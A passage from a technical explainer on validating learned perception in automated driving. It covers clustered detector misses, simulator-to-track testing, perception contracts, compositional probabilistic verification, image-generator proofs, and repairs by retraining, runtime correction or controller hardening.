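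The learned sampler also ended up with something like a region of uncertainty, although no engineer had built M+ or M− or specified where misses matter. At distances where a miss does no harm, it kept the detection probability between 98% and 99.9%, close to the stand-in's. It lowered the probability only as the gap shrank towards distances where failing to brake causes a crash.

This region consists of moments within a run, whereas the region in Algorithm 1 consists of starting situations. It can therefore include crashes that need misses of a particular length, such as the junction crash, which does not show up with M−. However, the sampler needed about a thousand closed-loop runs to learn this region for a single starting speed and gap.

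### Misses that come in clusters

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the steps. This is correct only if, given the 14 numbers, a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Innes and Ramamoorthy introduce the problem with a detector that is right 99% of the time and must miss an obstacle for one second, or 20 frames, to cause a crash. They calculate the probability as 0.01<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>.

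Suppose instead that the detector still misses 1% of pictures overall, but that after each miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next picture too. The probability that it misses 20 given pictures in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about one in 740. The two detectors have the same error rate on any ordinary test set.

| Misses in a row | Independent misses | Next miss 50% likely | Next miss 90% likely |
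|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10<sup>−14</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 5.3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 14 | 10<sup>−28</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 20 | 10<sup>−40</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses an example in which 14 misses lead to a crash. Seven independent misses have roughly the probability that Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated for their brake. If the brake's misses clustered as strongly as in the table's strongest case, the car might crash in about one in 190 encounters rather than one in 200 trillion. The 90% is an assumption, but the comparison shows that an estimate like 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> depends almost entirely on whether misses are independent.

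Innes and Ramamoorthy say they assume a well-calibrated stand-in. Calibration means, for example, that the detector misses 1% of obstacles with a predicted miss probability of 1%. It doesn't rule out clusters of misses. Suppose a detector always misses cars of one unusual colour, which make up 1% of traffic, and always detects the rest. A stand-in that doesn't take colour as an input would give every car a 1% chance of being missed in each frame, and it would be perfectly calibrated. Yet the detector would miss the car for 20 frames in a row in 1% of approaches.

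Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their 14 numbers leave out causes of missed detections such as weather, time of day and reflections from the road. They tested the stand-in on obstacles it had not been trained on, comparing pairs of one detected and one missed obstacle. It gave the detected obstacle a higher probability of detection in about 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The misses it did not predict may be random, or they may have causes outside the 14 numbers that last for a whole approach, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

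The Markov chain in the 2023 error model by Piazzoni and colleagues addresses part of this by estimating how often a miss follows a miss. It would also fit into the importance-sampling formula, with f and q depending on the previous frame's outcome as well as the distance. But the labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so they give little information about shorter misses. A chain that depends only on the previous frame also can't represent a car that the detector never recognises.

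Neither error model produces phantom objects, because both are fitted to errors on objects that exist. This doesn't matter in the braking test, because braking for a phantom can't violate the requirement. Piazzoni and colleagues note that rendered images do produce phantoms, but that someone would still have to check whether these resemble those from real sensors.

The estimate also applies only to this one encounter, with the same speed, gap and sudden stop in every run. To get a crash rate per kilometre, an engineer would have to multiply it by how often that encounter occurs per kilometre of driving, do the same for every other type of encounter, and add the results.

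### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim, Seshia and colleagues used the VerifAI toolkit to test whether failures found in a simulator also happen to a real car. Their car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road, then walked on. They rebuilt part of a Californian test site in the LGSVL simulator from laser scans and photographs. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

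The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests broke the requirement. The search drew the three values evenly from ranges the researchers chose, so the 2% does not estimate how often the car would fail in traffic.

They picked seven simulated tests and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform, 23 runs in all.

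| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of simulated failures (62.5%) were unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs of simulated passes were safe. If the simulation had no predictive value, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the percentages are imprecise. With eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that are also unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and one of the five violations was by only 6 centimetres.

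In the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attribute one other unsafe run to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and the remaining four to planning, in which Apollo alternated between yielding and driving on. They give causes only for the track runs, so a failure that occurred both in simulation and on the track may have had a different cause in each. Apollo's perception in these tests also relied on LiDAR, so the result is indirect evidence about cameras.

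The track runs varied a lot. One test was safe in simulation, with a smallest distance of 4.8 metres, but that distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings measured in four of the track runs back into the simulator and ran each five times. At the worst moment of a run, the simulated path still differed from the real one by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the simulated runs differed from each other by only 1 to 4. They conclude that the simulator is good enough to suggest track tests, but not to guarantee how the real car will behave.

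Track tests are too slow to replace the simulator. Setting up this test took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

### Do rendered pictures mislead a model in the same way?

A perception model can give the same answer for a real picture and its rendered copy but base it on different parts of the scene. If so, agreement on some pictures is a poor reason to expect agreement on others. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tested three networks, which predict a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, on 2,126 KITTI frames and their counterparts in Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of the same drives with the same camera positions.

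For each picture, their method searches for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The output depends most on the parts of the scene where the pixels had to change most. The method then averages the size of the change within each of 19 categories, such as road, car and sky. In the rendered pictures, the steering network depended more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. An engineer can then look at how the simulator draws those things.

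The longer *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether matching outputs imply matching evidence. The researchers trained ten image generators to produce synthetic versions of KITTI scenes and ran the three networks on 96 real images and their synthetic counterparts, giving 2,880 comparisons. The rank correlation between output agreement and the size of the shift in evidence was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, all three would be strongly negative.

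In 426 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic picture and the output looked like a good match but the evidence had moved considerably. That is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected if match quality and movement of the evidence were unrelated. "Good match" is relative, because the rule ranks the comparisons against each other. One lane-line example qualifies with an agreement score of 0.20 out of 1 because the average is 0.12. For the drivable area, the real and synthetic results overlapped by only 45% on average. With synthetic pictures this poor, a tester would often notice the problem from the outputs alone.

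Safaei and colleagues checked that their measure reacts when the evidence a network uses changes. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the picture, and another to keep using the road. Both copies matched the original's output equally well. The measure gave the patch 3.5 times the weight expected by chance for the first copy and 0.7 times for the second. It is less dependable on ordinary pictures, where a different way of locating the evidence gave similar results for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but almost unrelated ones for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11).

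None of these three networks detects obstacles, and neither study includes a closed loop. The results show that a rendered picture can change what a network relies on, but they do not show that the network would miss a different set of cars. Safaei and colleagues recommend the measure for selecting scenes that people should inspect, but say a good score does not prove safety.

An engineer could test more directly whether a particular counterexample occurs with a real camera. The engineer can park a car where the obstacle stood in the misread picture, in similar light, film several approaches with the real camera while a person drives, and run the network on the film. Nobody has to risk a crash, because the simulator has already shown what the brake does when the network misses the car. If the network does miss it, the recorded labels at each distance can replace the rendered pictures in the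 replay. Repeating this with different cars and at different times of day would give a rough measure of how often the misses occur and how long they last.

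## Can the same split prove safety or guide repair?

Dreossi and colleagues used M+ and M− only to search for failures and left proofs of safety to later work. A proof has to cover every situation, including those a search could skip, so each part of Algorithm 1 has to become stricter before it can support a proof.

A proof of safety has to cover every possible starting state, including those between the ones tested in simulation. The formulas for the simple brake do this, and they prove that 54% of the chart is safe under both models. A controller with a gearbox and several modes has no such formula, so an engineer would need a program that bounds all the states the car could reach.

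The proof also needs a worst case that allows every output the perception model might produce, in any order. M− is not enough because it is one particular behaviour, and a perception model that errs for only part of a run can do more harm, as at the junction.

Inside the region of uncertainty, some sequences of outputs from the perception model lead to a crash, so the proof has to show that the model never produces them. This is the hardest part because the proof has to cover every picture the camera could record there.

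### What perception has to get right

Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Verification without Compositional Specification for Learning-Based Systems*, proposed deriving the requirements for perception from a requirement on the whole system, which avoids the need to define a correct label. The loop between two programs in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* takes the same approach. A perception contract goes further by specifying which readings are acceptable in each situation.

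Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out two conditions a contract must meet. They start with a set R of safe states. From any state in R, a controller with perfect perception can always keep the car in R. The contract gives each true state x in R a set C(x) of allowed readings.

- Conformance: in every state x in R, and under every environmental condition that the contract covers, the perception model's reading lies in C(x).
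- Correctness: from every state x in R, whichever reading in C(x) the controller receives, the car's next state is also in R.

If correctness and conformance both hold, a car that starts in R is still in R after one step, and by the same argument after every later step. Correctness concerns only the controller and the physics, so a program can check it without any images. Only conformance involves the perception model.

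A contract with one variable is easy to work out by hand. The earlier car, for example, travels at 20 metres per second and needs 43.3 metres to stop, including its half-second delay. Suppose its perception model reports the distance to the obstacle 20 times a second, and the controller brakes to a complete stop after the first reading of 60 metres or less. The car must not hit the obstacle, and it must not start braking while the obstacle is more than 80 metres away. Until the car brakes, its speed is constant, so it travels 1 metre between readings and the true distance is the only variable.

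| True distance | Readings the contract allows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| more than 80 m | more than 60 m | a shorter reading causes needless braking |
| 44.3 to 80 m | any, including "no obstacle" | the next reading still comes in time |
| 43.3 to 44.3 m | 60 m or less | this is the last chance to brake |

This is the loosest contract that works, but relying on it would be reckless because the car's safety could depend on a single frame. An engineer would choose a stricter contract that implies this one, such as "the reading is never wrong by more than 15 metres". At 44.3 metres, the longest reading this allows is 59.3 metres, which triggers the brakes. Beyond 80 metres, every allowed reading is above 65 metres, so the brakes are not triggered.

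A contract can also handle the junction, which M− could not. Its correctness condition applies to every step and every allowed reading, so it covers detections that come late or disappear. At the junction, the contract would require the perception model to report the cross traffic within the first 0.75 seconds, while the car can still stop before the conflict zone.

Miao and colleagues report that researchers have built perception contracts for a lane-keeping car, a landing drone and formation flight. In the lane-keeping case, program analysis proved correctness, but the evidence for conformance came from a comparison with sample data. The proof therefore shows only that the car stays in its lane if the readings stay within the contract. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such a contract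 gives no measure of safety if the perception model breaks it.

### Splitting the car or splitting the drive

Three recent frameworks aim for a probability instead of a proof about every image. ScenicProver, by Vin and colleagues, splits the car into components, as compositional falsification does, and then splits its driving conditions. Watson and colleagues split the drive into scenarios and replace the perception model with a perception error model in each one. Pomalapally and colleagues split only the drive.

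| Framework | Must assume | Result | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScenicProver, by Vin and colleagues | the sensor makers' guarantees and a figure for braking | a lower bound on the probability of meeting the requirement, with a stated confidence | a simulated emergency brake and a simulated drone |
| Watson and colleagues | errors depend only on the scenario and a coarse description of the state | a worst-case failure probability for a simplified model | a taxiing aircraft and a model racing car |
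| Pomalapally and colleagues | a memoryless controller, and matching states where one piece of road meets the next | an estimate of the probability of meeting the requirement | a simulated car on seven routes with four requirements |

ScenicProver combines simulations, assumptions and formal proofs that the proof checker Lean 4 verifies. For the emergency brake, Vin and colleagues proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that full braking slows the car as intended in at least 99% of cases. Their proof about the median reading applies only where both sensor guarantees do, which is in 35% of the test conditions. They could therefore run all the simulations in the other 65%.

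After eight hours of simulation, the lower bound on the brake's probability of keeping its distance was 94.59% with the split and 91.55% without it. The split analysis gave a higher bound in 15 minutes than the unsplit one did in eight hours. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the sensors' rated conditions covered 53% of cases, and the split raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

These tests did not include a vision network. The brake's "camera" is the true distance plus a small random error, so the 94.59% comes from a test of the method, not of a real perception model. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the brake's proofs by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. The risk of using AI-written proofs is limited because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean rejects any faulty proof. These checks would not catch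 a wrong assumption about a sensor.

Watson and colleagues used a real vision network, Boeing's TaxiNet, which estimates from a picture of the taxiway how far an aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. They sorted Boeing's pictures into bright and dark. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. Each scenario lasts 20 time steps in one kind of light, and the aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres off the centreline or turned by more than 35 degrees. The results in the table are for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting in the central band and pointing roughly straight.

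| Light in the two scenarios | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| all pictures pooled | 30.7% |

A single error model for all images would have overstated the danger tenfold in good light and understated it by almost half in the dark.

The framework can also bound the risk when the order of the scenarios is unknown. If the probability of failure in each scenario is at most ε, the probability of any failure in k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. With bright and dark scenarios in any order, the smallest ε that Watson and colleagues report is 0.306, which gives a bound of 97% after ten scenarios, too high to be useful. For bright scenarios alone, they could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 10% after ten.

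They warn against taking these probabilities literally because they come from a coarse model. The model has only 15 positions and headings, and it draws each misreading independently given the state and the light. If real misreadings come in clusters, the true risk could be much higher.

Pomalapally and colleagues handle requirements that depend on what happened earlier, such as "no more than one near-stop", by carrying a summary of the history from one piece of road to the next. They compared their estimates with 1,000 complete simulations for each of the seven routes. The estimates were within 8 percentage points of the complete simulations in 27 of 28 combinations of route and requirement. In the other combination, their estimate was 43% and the complete simulations gave 31%. They attribute this gap to cars entering a piece of road in states that the simulations of that piece had rarely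 covered.

Splitting by components has a similar weakness, because a contract tested in one set of states may fail in the states the complete car reaches. Vin and colleagues avoid this by simulating the whole system in the conditions their proofs don't cover.

### Covering every picture

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026) attempts a safety proof that covers the camera images. It replaces the camera of an emergency braking system with a small learned image generator that takes the car's state and a few other numbers as input. In the newest version, these numbers represent physical conditions such as lighting, each within a fixed range. A verifier can compute bounds on all the images the generator could produce, the distances the perception network could estimate from them, and the resulting braking. The extra numbers can change arbitrarily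 from step to step, so the worst case includes long runs of errors.

The starting distances, from 0 to 60 metres, and speeds, from 0 to 30 metres per second, are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. The procedure first simulates many starts and pictures in each cell and marks the cell as unsafe if any run fails. It then uses the slower bounding methods to try to prove the remaining cells safe. With an older greyscale generator, 3,464 cells were unsafe and 6,536 were proved safe, whereas the best earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them for the cells that the earlier method could not decide. With the new colour generator, the procedure decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

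Simple random sampling found most of the failing runs, but this is weak evidence against a more directed search because most of these failures have little to do with perception. Full braking slows this car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so by a rough calculation, about 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain starts from which even immediate full braking could not stop the car in time. Perception or the controller could have decided the outcome only in the other 200 or so unsafe cells. The procedure does not separate the two groups, but a map under M+ would.

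The proof also applies only to the generated 32 × 32 pixel pictures, and there is no guarantee that it holds for images from a real camera. More accurate perception can make the proof harder. In about ten hours of computing per network, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a simple network whose distance readings were off by 0.38 metres on average. With a larger network of a different design, whose average error was 0.17 metres, it proved only ten safe.

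### Retraining on the failures

Even without a proof, the failures a search finds are useful as training data. The VerifAI toolkit can add misread images, and new ones like them, to the training set. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this for Boeing's experimental taxiing system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*. They simulated taxiing in many conditions, searched for runs in which the aircraft strayed from the centreline, and investigated the causes. Retraining the network on the results removed several kinds of failure and improved overall performance.

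An engineer can use the closed-loop search to choose which pictures to collect. In the error counts that Watson and colleagues report for TaxiNet, the network correctly classified 499 dark pictures of an aircraft that was in the central band and pointing straight, but classified 621 others as turned to one side. These errors push the steering the same way each time, whereas errors in random directions would partly cancel out. The engineer could start by adding dark pictures of aircraft pointing straight.

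Once the network has been retrained on the old failures, they are no longer a fair test, so the engineer has to sample new pictures from the region of uncertainty.

### Correcting the readings while driving

Miao and colleagues leave the network and the controller unchanged and put a correction between them. A contract lists the readings possible in a given state, and they use it in reverse to find the states compatible with a given reading. The correction picks the riskiest of these states, for example the one closest to the car in front, and passes it to the controller.

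A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, learned the reverse contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings collected over three hours of simulated driving. The test system was an adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, which used one network to detect the vehicle ahead and another to detect the lane lines. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods.

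With perfect perception, all 54 scenarios were safe. With the real networks and no correction, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and perception errors caused the other 45 to end in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and those runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The researchers chose five of the six kinds of weather for their difficulty, so these results don't give a failure rate for ordinary driving.

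Miao and colleagues prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the true state is always among the states it considers. On test data this condition held 91.2% of the time, and they trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when it did not. The steering method also mattered. With the correction and the same perception networks, roads and weather, one method was safe in 6 of 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in all 15. Presumably the third method kept the car out of the states where the learned contract was wrong.

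The proof also needs a ranking of states by risk, in which any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. Such a ranking usually exists when following another car in a lane, but not at the junction, where braking is safe far from the conflict zone and driving on is safe close to it. The controller therefore has no single state it could safely assume.

### Hardening the controller

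The other repair is to change the controller so that it tolerates a known error. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates this for controllers written in Event-B, a formal modelling language. Its example is a pool heater that must bring water to between 30 and 40 °C, using a thermometer that can be wrong by up to 3 °C. If the water is at 32 °C and the thermometer shows 29 °C, the original controller may heat it by 11 degrees, to 43 °C.

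A hardened controller considers every temperature compatible with the reading. For a reading of 29, the water could be anywhere from 26 to 32 °C. Heating by at least 4 degrees is enough for the coldest case, and heating by at most 8 is safe for the warmest. With a reading of r and an error of at most e, the safe change lies between

30 + e − r and 40 − e − r

so a safe choice exists as long as e is no more than 5 °C. With a worse thermometer, no controller could guarantee the requirement from the reading alone, and the engineer would have to buy a better one or accept a wider range.

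The tool first looks for an action that the original controller would have allowed in every possible true state. Sometimes no such action exists. Suppose the controller may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees when the water is already within range, and the thermometer shows 28 °C. The water could be at 25 °C and need at least 5 degrees of heating, or at 31 °C, where the original rule allows at most 4. The tool then drops the original rule and permits any action that is safe in all possible states, which here means heating by 5 to 9 degrees.

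The method needs a known limit on the error, so it suits inaccurate measurements better than missed objects. When a detector misses a car, the error has no such limit, and the controller would have to act as if an unseen car could always be there.

### Better perception or a smaller region?

Retraining leaves the region of uncertainty unchanged and makes crashes inside it rarer. A new controller changes the region itself, though not always in the expected way. The simple brake has three obvious variants:

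| Controller | Unsafe even with perfect perception | Region of uncertainty | Safe with any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| warns for 1 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 37.1% | 9.2% | 53.7% |
| warns for 1 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 29.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| brakes at once at 4 m/s² | 22.2% | 5.6% | 72.2% |

Harder braking barely shrinks the region because it also prevents crashes from some starts that used to crash even with perfect perception. Many of these starts are now safe only if the classifier works. Dropping the warning shrinks the region by more than a third. The percentages are shares of the chart, not of real traffic.

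The drawback is more needless braking. Without the warning, a falsely detected car triggers the brakes immediately and the driver has no chance to intervene. Uber added its one-second delay because of false alarms, so a controller that relies less on correct detections can create pressure to weaken it again. Better perception doesn't add needless braking, but its benefit is harder to establish because it depends on images that nobody has tested yet.

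The two repairs also require different retesting. Retraining the classifier leaves the maps valid but restarts the image search, while changing the controller requires new maps but leaves the list of misread pictures valid. For the simple brake, it makes sense to settle the controller first, because engineers don't have to collect pictures for any start that the new controller makes safe with any classifier.
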